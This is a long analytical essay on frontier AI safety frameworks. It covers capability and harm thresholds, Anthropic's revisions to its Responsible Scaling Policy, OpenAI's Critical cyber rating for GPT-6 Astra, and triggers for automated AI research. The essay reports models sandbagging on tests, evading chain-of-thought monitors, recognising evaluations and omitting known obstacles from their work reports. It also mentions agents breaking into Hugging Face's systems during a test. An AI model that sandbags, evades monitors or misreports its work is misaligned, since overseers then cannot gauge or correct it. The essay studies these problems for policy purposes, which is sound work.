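OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks describes what a model can do, while Google's describes the real-world effects of people being able to use the model. The same system can meet one definition and not the other, as Anterola and colleagues' formula for expected harm (attempts × chance of success × harm per success) shows.

Suppose that 200 groups a year try to disrupt large companies, 2% of them succeed and each success costs $500 million. Expected harm is 200 × 0.02 × $500 million, or $2 billion a year. A developer then builds a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, which is enough for OpenAI's Critical threshold. What it does to expected harm depends on everyone else:

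| Situation | Attempts | Chance of success | Expected harm per year | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 200 | 2% | $2 billion | None |
| Defenders repair flaws slowly | 200 | 10% | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| Defenders use AI to repair most flaws first | 200 | 2.2% | $2.2 billion | $0.2 billion |

If "severe scale" meant $5 billion a year in added harm, the model would cross a harm threshold in the second row but not in the third, even though its ability is identical in both. Conversely, a less skilled model that raised attempts to 2,000 and left the success rate at 2% would bring expected harm to $20 billion without finding any unknown flaws. OpenAI's Critical definition would not cover that model, though the High definition, which includes attacks at scale, might.

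Thresholds based on harm take defences into account, and Google DeepMind cites automated defence as one reason not to demand even higher security for models that help with cyberattacks. But while a laboratory can test whether a model finds software flaws, it has to guess how many criminals will try to use the model and how quickly hospitals will update their software. An unchanged model could also cross a harm threshold if defenders fell behind.

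According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Google's tracked and critical levels for biological and chemical threats differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and the framework does not explain how to tell them apart in practice. An outsider could repeat all of Google's tests and still not know which level the results implied.

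OpenAI roughly follows the procedure Koessler and colleagues recommend, starting from severe harms and working back to the capabilities that would make them more likely. The weak point is the link between harm and capability, which someone has to revisit whenever attackers or defences change.

### How Anthropic moved away from levels

Anthropic began with a scheme of levels and gave up much of it within three years. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) tracked dangerous capabilities rather than generality, but grouped them into steps, each requiring stricter safeguards than the last.

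In the 2023 policy, a level could apply to a whole model as well as to its safeguards. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in as it learned more. It also promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below.

The October 2024 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy kept the term "AI Safety Level" only for groups of safeguards and introduced separate capability thresholds to determine when a model needed them. Anthropic explained that this would let it match safeguards to specific abilities instead of broad categories of model. For instance, a model that could help with biological weapons might need strong filters on biology without needing every other protection that a higher level might call for.

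That revision also downgraded one of the original triggers. In 2023 Anthropic automatically required stronger safeguards once a model reached a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability to copy itself, keep itself running and adjust to obstacles without human help. In 2024 the threshold became a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing and faster preparation but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer believed the ability, at the level first chosen, called for ASL-3 protection. OpenAI made a similar change in 2025, reclassifying autonomous replication as a subject for research.

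Anthropic caught this false alarm while the trigger was still only a written policy. A trigger can describe a frightening ability without being tied to a particular route to harm, and Anthropic set this one before working out the route. The checkpoint is a reasonable fix because it attaches a light requirement to a poorly understood ability.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests one level ahead. It explained in the changelog that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so it made more sense to reconsider the whole list whenever the company upgraded its safeguards. In version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, Anthropic also abandoned fixed lists of controls for future levels, which it had found "overly rigid". For each threshold, the policy now describes the argument a developer should be able to make, such as a strong case that using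 or stealing its model will not make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic still uses the name ASL for the protections around existing models.

Anthropic's experience is evidence against using levels as triggers, even levels based on danger, because dangerous abilities arrive at different times and need different protections. A scale of general ability would make this problem worse by mixing dangerous abilities with harmless ones.

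But the 2026 rewrite also weakened Anthropic's commitments about what happens after a model crosses a threshold, for reasons that had little to do with levels. The earlier policy committed the company to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new one separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic (2026) argued that it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described protection against the most capable states as "currently not possible". The policy adds that if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. These arguments concern feasibility and competition, so a company could have replaced its levels with separate thresholds and still kept its commitments binding.

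### The zone of ambiguity

A capability threshold is only as good as the tests that show whether a model has crossed it. The February 2026 post describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed one. The models knew enough biology to pass most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

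Anthropic put the stronger safeguards in place as a precaution, which helps protect the public from its own models. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it had to tell them that it was uncertain, which made what it called a weak case for action across the industry. Anthropic (2026) also found it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

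OpenAI also acted before it was certain. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that its models' scores on hacking challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, so the company planned as though every new model could reach the High threshold. When capabilities improve that quickly, a developer that waits for conclusive evidence will probably build its safeguards too late.

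One defense of capability thresholds is that even an imprecise trigger can lead companies to build safeguards. Anthropic says its policy pushed staff to develop better filters for dangerous requests and answers, which it activated in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. It adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. Anthropic is assessing its own policy here, and nobody can observe what it would have built without the policy, but the filters exist and their activation date is public.

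Another reply is to shift the burden of proof to developers, so that doubt about a model's safety counts against them. Since 2024 Anthropic's policy has called for a positive argument that a model is safe enough, instead of relying on tests fixed in advance. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out the evidence on each threat and the risk that remains after safeguards. In some cases an outside reviewer must examine a version with few or no redactions. But the developer still mostly decides whether its own argument is good enough.

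Google uses tracked levels to trigger a lighter response before the risk becomes severe. The GovAI commentary supports this approach and suggests that other companies consider it. The earlier threshold also needs clear wording, or it will add a second boundary for the company to argue about.

Test results are also more ambiguous for some dangers than for others. Nobody can safely test whether a novice could release a biological weapon with a model's help, so testers must rely on stand-ins such as quizzes and harmless laboratory tasks. Cybersecurity can be tested more directly, because a model can attack real software in a sealed environment. If it produces a working attack on a previously unknown flaw, it has demonstrated much of the ability that the threshold describes.

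### Models that underperform on tests

All of these replies depend on a model showing testers what it can do. Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

The clearest recent evidence comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose, or sandbag, without being caught. Astra also had more control than its predecessor over its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there, which leaves less evidence for monitors that read this reasoning. OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which staff told the model to evade detection,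 and that Astra otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The results therefore don't establish that Astra habitually sandbags.

Sandbagging can make a model look worse at hacking than it is, but not better, because a model cannot fake a working attack. High scores therefore remain good evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, while low scores become weaker evidence that it has not. OpenAI's framework calls for testing methods that overcome sandbagging or, if that isn't possible, a cautious estimate of what the model could do if it tried. Testers can also look at results from real use, where there is no test for the model to recognise.

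A model that can hide its skill at hacking can presumably also hide its skill at mathematics or planning, so a score for its level of generality would be unreliable too. A broad set of tests might reveal an inconsistency, such as a model that programs very well but fails to find simple flaws in code. However, a tester who suspected the model of hiding its skills could make that comparison without using levels.

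### The first Critical rating

Astra was also the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, which makes it a rare example of a severe trigger in practice. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated High. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It had reached that view the night before, based on several days of test results and expert opinion.

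OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work led by experts, it broke into a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

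This is much stronger evidence than a biology quiz, but interpreting it still requires judgement. The definition refers to "many" well-defended critical systems, while OpenAI's public examples concern browser software and an operating system, so outsiders have to trust the company's conclusion that the ability extends further.

In response to the finding, OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements from 7 August, and it monitored every use of the model with tools. It also tightened isolation, restricted network access and strengthened protection of the model's weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

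The threshold was only one cause of the slowdown. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test that did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the slower pace to both the threshold and the break-in. It describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models intended for release. The September post links that pause to the Hugging Face incident. The rating is more clearly connected to two other measures. OpenAI gives its concern about Critical capabilities as the reason for monitoring all Astra's work with tools and for applying the strictest security to its training and testing.

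OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and wrote that the new security standards had caused great cost and delay. The monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

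OpenAI's framework called for a halt to further development at Critical until the company had specified suitable safeguards, but OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests of Astra under the new controls. On 28 August it restarted the large training run it had held back. On 1 September it announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released Astra to the public on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

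OpenAI can reasonably argue that it had the safeguards ready by the time it confirmed the rating. But in 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and in mid-August 2026 it was still planning the revision. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document. OpenAI defined the threshold well in advance but worked out much of the required response after the warning came, and it decided for itself whether that response was adequate. This weakens the argument that writing triggers early keeps a company from setting its standards under pressure to launch.

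Some of the safeguards appear to have improved the model. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the models' restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, models were given very difficult hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. That result deserves some caution, since a model that recognised the simulation might behave well only in simulations.

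Astra's ratings also differed by danger, with Notebookcheck reporting that the model remained at High for biological and chemical risks. Under a single overall safety level, OpenAI would have had to either apply Critical restrictions to biology, where the test results did not justify them, or treat Astra's hacking as only High. With separate ratings, it could concentrate the extra controls on cyberattacks and unauthorised actions by the model.

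The restrictions on Astra also hindered defenders. OpenAI at first limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defensive work to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from using the model to fix their own weaknesses. On 5 November, OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model trained to find and fix flaws within limits that researchers set, and announced that it was expanding access for trusted defenders.

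## Automated AI research as a trigger

Automated AI research means AI systems doing, or greatly speeding up, the research and engineering that produces better AI. Companies list it beside biological weapons and cyberattacks in their frontier safety frameworks, but unlike those, it harms nobody directly. The worry is that a developer would use it to build models that are better at hacking, biology, deception and things nobody has thought to test, perhaps before anyone had safeguards ready.

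In version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic argues that automating AI research could by itself speed up progress so much that every other threat in the policy's table, and more, would develop very quickly. Anterola and colleagues do not apply their formula for expected harm to automated research because it has no single route to harm and could worsen many dangers, including loss of control over AI systems and the concentration of power.

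The trigger therefore provides some of the coverage that people want from a generality threshold, because it applies to the process that would produce unlisted dangers. It is also based on a specific ability that developers can test for, although the definitions show how hard that testing is.

### Three companies' definitions

The table gives Anthropic's current definition, OpenAI's from its 2025 Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its framework. OpenAI calls the category AI self-improvement.

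| Company | Replacing or assisting researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost | Progress runs at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI, High | The effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | None |
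| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
| Google DeepMind | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost | Use of AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates |

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it meets either of two tests, and OpenAI's Critical level also requires meeting only one of its two. Google sets separate thresholds for acceleration and automation. OpenAI's High level is much easier to reach than the others because a model can qualify as a good assistant without replacing any researchers.

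Anthropic's threshold also extends beyond AI research. It covers systems that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in any field where fast progress might threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons development. For now, Anthropic evaluates models only on AI research, which probably suits current models best and is easier to assess.

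### Replacing the research staff

"Competitive cost" in Anthropic's replacement test means within a factor of five. Suppose the company's researchers cost $1 billion a year. Models that could do all their work for $5 billion a year would qualify. The allowance is sensible because a company might pay extra for models it can copy and run around the clock.

The replacement test is demanding because models must be able to replace everyone. Suppose AI does 90% of the work on a typical project almost instantly, while people still need their usual time for the other 10%. Projects would finish in about a tenth of the time, but the company would still need its people, so the models would fail the test. A second test, based on speed, is meant to catch such cases.

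Recent evidence suggests that full replacement is some way off, at least in ordinary office research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its general index of AI capability. Epoch studies trends in AI and does not train leading models, so its tasks differ from those at Anthropic or OpenAI. Still, the result shows that a top score on a general index does not establish that a model can replace staff.

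### Why double the rate means 81-fold

Anthropic's speed test concerns the rate of progress in AI's "aggregate capabilities". One way to measure that progress is by growth in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold.

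Anthropic defines double the rate as two years of baseline progress in a single year. Because growth compounds, the two years' gains multiply:

one year at baseline = 3 × 3 = 9

two years at baseline = 9 × 9 = 81

Doubling the multiple instead would set a much lower threshold, because an 18-fold gain equals about 1.3 years of baseline progress (log 18 ÷ log 9).

The ninefold figure is only an example, so 81-fold is an illustration of the rule rather than the threshold itself. Anthropic's 2025 policy had much the same rule but used a rough estimate of 35-fold growth a year for 2018 to 2024, so double the rate came to about 1,000-fold.

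Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity may not double the rate of progress, since twice the input need not give twice the output. In the example, computing power could also limit progress. Even if automation speeds up work on algorithms, computing power might still grow only threefold in the year, because chips and power stations take time to build. To reach an 81-fold gain, algorithms would then have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of ordinary improvement (3 × 3 × 3) in one. So research on algorithms would have to go three times as fast to double the overall rate.

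This makes the threshold hard to cross by accident. It also means AI could be doing much of a company's research well before the speed test registered anything.

### How the wording changed

Anthropic has rewritten this threshold several times in less than two years:

- In October 2024 it added a threshold for systems that could significantly advance AI development. It thought the ability might also be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.
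- In March 2025 it split the threshold in two. The lower part covered fully automating entry-level AI research, and the higher part covered a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling.
- In April 2026, soon after the February rewrite of the whole policy, it changed how it would decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. It described the revision as mostly clarification, with some changes of substance to match what it had meant.
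- In July 2026 it ruled out one reading of "acceleration".

The July change covers the case where AI maintains the pace of progress without increasing it. Suppose effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, but would now grow only threefold without AI's help because easy discoveries have run out. If AI tools bring growth back to ninefold, progress is twice as fast as it would be without them, but no faster than before. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold. It reasons that such a trend may simply continue, and it wants the threshold to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better AI produces still better AI at an increasing pace. Anthropic admits in the same changelog entry that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

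The reasoning is sound if the danger is runaway speed, but weaker if the danger is that people no longer understand or control the research. In the example, AI would account for half the company's progress, and staff might be unable to check much of its work, yet neither part of the threshold would necessarily apply. A separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings partly fills this gap by covering systems that have wide access inside AI companies and could plausibly sabotage the training or testing of their successors.

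The revisions also removed the 2025 entry-level threshold, leaving the policy without an early step. The current text suggests that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with lighter requirements. OpenAI already has a similar threshold in its High level.

Anthropic made the latest changes when it was already struggling to rule out that the threshold had been crossed. That timing will attract suspicion even if each change has a good reason. Its changelog at least lets outsiders see which way the definition has moved, and the July revision made the threshold harder to cross.

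### A common floor

Because companies word their thresholds differently, an outside auditor cannot easily apply one test to all of them. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that every company would share, though each could set a stricter one. They would measure AI progress, establish its baseline trend, and check whether a new model breaks that trend. The minimum threshold is progress at five times the baseline rate for three months.

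That sounds far more extreme than Anthropic's doubled rate, but the two are equal in one respect. If progress runs at r times its usual rate for t months, the extra progress, measured in months at the old rate, is

extra progress = (r − 1) × t

If AI advances at five times the usual rate for three months, it ends up (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months ahead of where it would have been. If it advances at double the rate for a year, the lead is the same, (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 months.

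Officials and safety teams have a year to notice and react if progress runs at double the rate, but only three months if it runs at five times the rate. Those three months would bring 15 months' worth of progress. The faster burst could begin and end between two of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

A fixed fivefold cut-off would also miss a steady fourfold rate, even though a single year at that rate would put AI (4 − 1) × 12 = 36 months ahead of where the usual rate would have taken it. Regulators could instead set the threshold at, say, 12 months of extra progress within any year. Progress at four times the usual rate would then cross the threshold after four months.

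### The test on Claude Mythos Preview

For Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, the method gives a rate of 43.58 points a year on a scale of AI capability, about 2.66 times the baseline of 16.36.

| Rule | Rate needed, points per year | Does 43.58 reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the baseline | 32.72 | Yes |
| Five times the baseline | 81.80 | No |

A rule based only on whether progress had doubled would therefore have counted Mythos Preview as fast enough, while the proposed common floor would not. How long the speedup lasts also matters. At 2.66 times the usual rate, AI gains 1.66 months of extra progress every month, so it would take a little over seven months to gain the 12 extra months that both rules treat as serious.

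The same ratio would not be enough to cross Anthropic's own threshold, which has two further conditions. Progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase. A ratio of 2.66 at one model doesn't establish this, because a larger training run or someone's good idea could produce the same jump.

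The result also depends on the baseline. If the earlier trend had been 22 points a year instead of 16.36, the ratio would have fallen just below two. A company could quite possibly move the baseline that far by choosing which earlier models to include, without falsifying anything.

### Telling AI's contribution from everything else

Anthropic's policy names more staff, more computing power and general gains in productivity as the main rival explanations for faster progress. These tend to grow along with the use of AI. A company that has just raised a lot of money will hire people, buy chips and run more AI agents in the same year, and nobody can observe how much progress it would have made without the agents.

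The policy partly addresses this problem by requiring only a plausible case, not certainty, that automation is substantially responsible. Doubt about the cause should therefore not by itself keep a model below the threshold. But "plausible" and "substantially" are both open to interpretation, and Anthropic decides whether the standard is met.

Direct evidence of how a company does its research would help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 paper, argues that capability benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their research, and proposes other indicators for companies and outside groups to track. These include the share of research spending that goes to capital, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert human oversight.

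Each of these indicators measures something that a benchmark cannot. If AI is replacing researchers, the share of the budget spent on computing should rise and the share spent on salaries should fall. If AI has taken over coding, researchers should be spending less of the week writing code and more of it choosing problems or checking results. A rise in subversion would be a reason for more safeguards even if the pace of research had not changed. None of the indicators is decisive, because spending on computing also rises when a company trains bigger models with the same staff, and researchers may spend more time checking AI's work because the work is poor.

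Facts about particular projects are easier to establish, because a company can report them without estimating what would have happened otherwise. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI. That fact does not measure speed, however, and OpenAI did not rate that version of Astra High for self-improvement. AI was therefore helping to supervise a leading model's training before any model OpenAI had released reached even the lower of its two self-improvement thresholds.

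Such facts could support an early, light regulatory duty. A company might have to notify officials once AI systems run experiments or supervise training without a person approving each step.

### Which baseline, and progress in what?

OpenAI compares progress with 2024, so the bar doesn't rise as AI speeds up research, but that baseline grows less relevant as budgets, methods and staff change. Google refers to "historical rates" without specifying a period. Anthropic's two baselines guard against picking a slow period for comparison, but both depend on knowing how fast research progresses without significant help from AI. That becomes harder to estimate as AI does more of the research and the last period without such help grows more distant.

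Someone also has to decide what counts as progress. The trigger has the same difficulty here as the levels of generality, because measuring "aggregate capabilities" means combining many skills into one total. The rule depends on how fast that total rises instead of how high it is, but the choice of skills still affects the result.

Which company appears to be ahead can depend on whether a regulator uses an overall capability index or one for a specific domain. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scored 166 on Epoch's overall index, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but scored 164 on the software engineering version, three points behind Fable 5.1. A regulator concerned about automated AI research might prefer the software engineering version, because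 software engineering makes up a large part of that research. A breakthrough in mathematics could also push the overall index above its trend while the skills needed for AI research improved at their usual pace.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes OpenAI's proposal that developers show their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of shared thresholds. To judge when a model has reached one, OpenAI would use a simpler measure, perplexity (how well a model predicts text), alongside other tests. It has published how its models' perplexity scores changed over time.

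Using perplexity avoids arguments over which exams to include, and every developer of language models can calculate it. To compare companies, though, an auditor would need to test all their models on the same text and make sure that none had been trained on it. Perplexity also measures general ability, so it could show that progress was speeding up without showing that automated AI research was the cause. The proposal leaves open where to set the first threshold.

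### Acting before the speed-up is over

A rule based on observed progress can seem to trigger too late. By the time anyone has measured a doubled rate of progress for a year, the extra year's worth of progress has already happened, and the models it produced already exist.

The companies' definitions partly meet this objection. Anthropic's test applies if the company observes or expects a doubled rate, so a convincing forecast is enough to trigger it. OpenAI's Critical level pairs its measure of speed with a test of ability, and a developer can in principle examine a research agent before putting it to work. But forecasts are easier to dispute than measurements, and staff who want to continue a project can find reasons to expect a slowdown.

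This is an argument for using both ability and speed. Tests of ability can be run early, but they may not accurately predict what a model does in a real laboratory, as Epoch's trial of office tasks suggests. Measurements of speed reflect what has happened, including effects that no test anticipated, but they are only available later. A sensible rule would require preparation and closer monitoring in response to the early evidence and keep the measured speed-up as a backstop.

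Internal use makes it even harder to time checks on a model. For most misuse, a model becomes much more dangerous once the public can use it, so checks before release catch much of the risk. But a developer can run thousands of copies of an unreleased model on its own AI research, and a rule tied to release would not apply until the model had done much of that work.

Anthropic now requires its Risk Reports to cover any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public.

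Thirty days is quick for company reporting, but if progress runs at five times the usual rate, that period covers what would normally take five months. The thirty days begin only when Anthropic makes its determination, and the duty to publish does not require the company to stop using the model in the meantime.

OpenAI also applies controls before release. Its November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes keeping models in sealed environments during research, then testing their alignment and closely monitoring their behaviour during internal use. Controls like these do not depend on estimates of the rate of progress, which is a considerable advantage when the timing of the danger is so hard to predict.

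### What Anthropic's threshold requires

If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic's recommendations for the industry become much stricter. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that:

- no user, even one with the backing of a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model;
- no insider could use it to cause one, up to and including the chief executive;
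- the model has not acquired dangerous goals in training, or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own.

Protection against theft would probably need to roughly match RAND's security level 4, the second highest of five. Including the chief executive is unusual and reflects the worry about concentrated power, since whoever controls an automated research staff needs far fewer people to agree with them.

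Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research and to improve its testing of safeguards and of the model's alignment. It also plans to reach a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from the company's published principles.

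Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it concludes that the model has crossed the same threshold. Its requirements for external review and its promises to delay development both depend on this label. A Risk Report on a highly capable model needs external review if the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. One of the promises to delay applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

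A great deal therefore depends on a single finding, which the company makes about itself using a definition it has found hard to apply. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has been able to request an external review whether or not a model has crossed the threshold. This is a useful safeguard because it does not require anyone to settle how fast AI is improving.

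### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

OpenAI has already rated a model as reaching its lower threshold. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with them, rates Astra High for self-improvement and Sol below High. It describes Astra as the first model rated High in this category that OpenAI has deployed externally, which leaves open whether an internal model reached that level earlier.

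The self-improvement rating distinguishes Astra from Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) notes that both models are Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, so a company that tracked only those categories would have put them in the same class.

The card describes the evaluations that OpenAI used for the High rating and, separately, how self-improvement could lead to harm. Under the 2025 definition, the evidence must address whether Astra helps OpenAI's researchers, relative to 2024, as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. That is a far weaker claim than saying Astra could replace those researchers. Astra can meet this definition and still fall short of Epoch's standard for an employee, so the two findings do not conflict.

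It is hard to tell what the rating itself changed. OpenAI writes that it applied its strongest safeguards yet to both models, including Sol, which had not reached High. It also tightened internal security against misuse by people and unauthorised behaviour by models. The Critical rating for cybersecurity already called for strict controls, so OpenAI might have taken some of these measures regardless of Astra's self-improvement score.

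In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter review of the card, Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI for admitting that Astra had reached High rather than dodging the question. Mowshowitz adds that the company increased monitoring and checked the model's alignment, but doubts these steps would be enough when they mattered most.

Other findings in the card partly support that doubt. Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Both new models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. This is an annoyance in a chatbot, but when a system runs experiments, some of which will be safety tests, the people in charge may think a method works when it does not. Under Anthropic's policy, once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, the developer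 has to consider that AI may have manipulated the evidence.

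## Whether general capability predicts specific dangers

A rule that tracks generality can prevent specific harms only if a model's general ability tells regulators something about its dangerous abilities. The argument that it does has five steps:

1. AI models' abilities tend to rise together.
2. A general score therefore forecasts dangerous abilities.
3. General scores are cheaper to produce than tests for particular dangers, and harder to contest.
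4. They also cover dangers that nobody has listed.
5. Rules should therefore follow generality.

Researchers have repeatedly tested the claim that abilities rise together, and it holds up well. The rest of the argument depends on how closely those abilities are linked and on which models a regulator has to compare.

### One factor behind many tests

Suppose researchers have a hundred models' scores on twelve tests. A standard technique, principal component analysis, finds the weighted average of the scores that captures the most variation among the models. If the tests measured twelve unrelated abilities, this average would capture little more than a twelfth of the variation. With real AI models, it usually captures more than half.

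Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found this pattern in models from 2024 and earlier. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found it again in newer models, using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tracked the factor over time.

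| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation that one factor captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 27 base models and 26 chat models | 12 | 78% for base models, 71% for chat models |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96, counting different settings of one model separately | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 39, from 2019 to 2025 | 14 | A peak of 92%, then a fall to 64% as reasoning models appeared |

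Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned the pattern into a measuring scale, which Epoch AI uses for its Capabilities Index. Few models have taken every test, so the method estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each test from whatever results exist. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Its formula is

predicted score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

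where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and the slope depends on how widely the test's questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above that should score about 88%.

Predictions based on one number per model account for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on tests with more than 40 results. But Ho and colleagues write that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do, and that they assumed otherwise for simplicity.

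### What the general factor leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that remains after removing the general factor. The general factor captured about half the variation, less than in the studies above. Models scored high on a second, much weaker factor if they were good at acting as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". This factor is only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding.

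Other results suggest the unevenness is greater in some fields than others. *DEPART* (2026), a study of language models in many languages, found that a model's overall strength accounted for 67% of the variation on tests of language understanding. On reasoning tests, overall strength typically moved a model's score by about 6 percentage points, while the model's particular fit with each test moved it by about 12.

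The general factor also partly reflects when models were released. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so scores on any two tests will appear related if the comparison includes both old and new models. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half the variation in the factor. After Zhu adjusted for date, the factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of that drop is very uncertain, but a large general factor remained.

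Epoch offers two explanations for the factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate but rise together because developers pay to train each of the many that customers want. Test scores look much the same in both worlds, but a regulator would choose a different threshold in each, because an ability that no developer has paid to train should appear in the deep world and not in the contingent one. Epoch takes Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent world.

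### From a general score to a dangerous one

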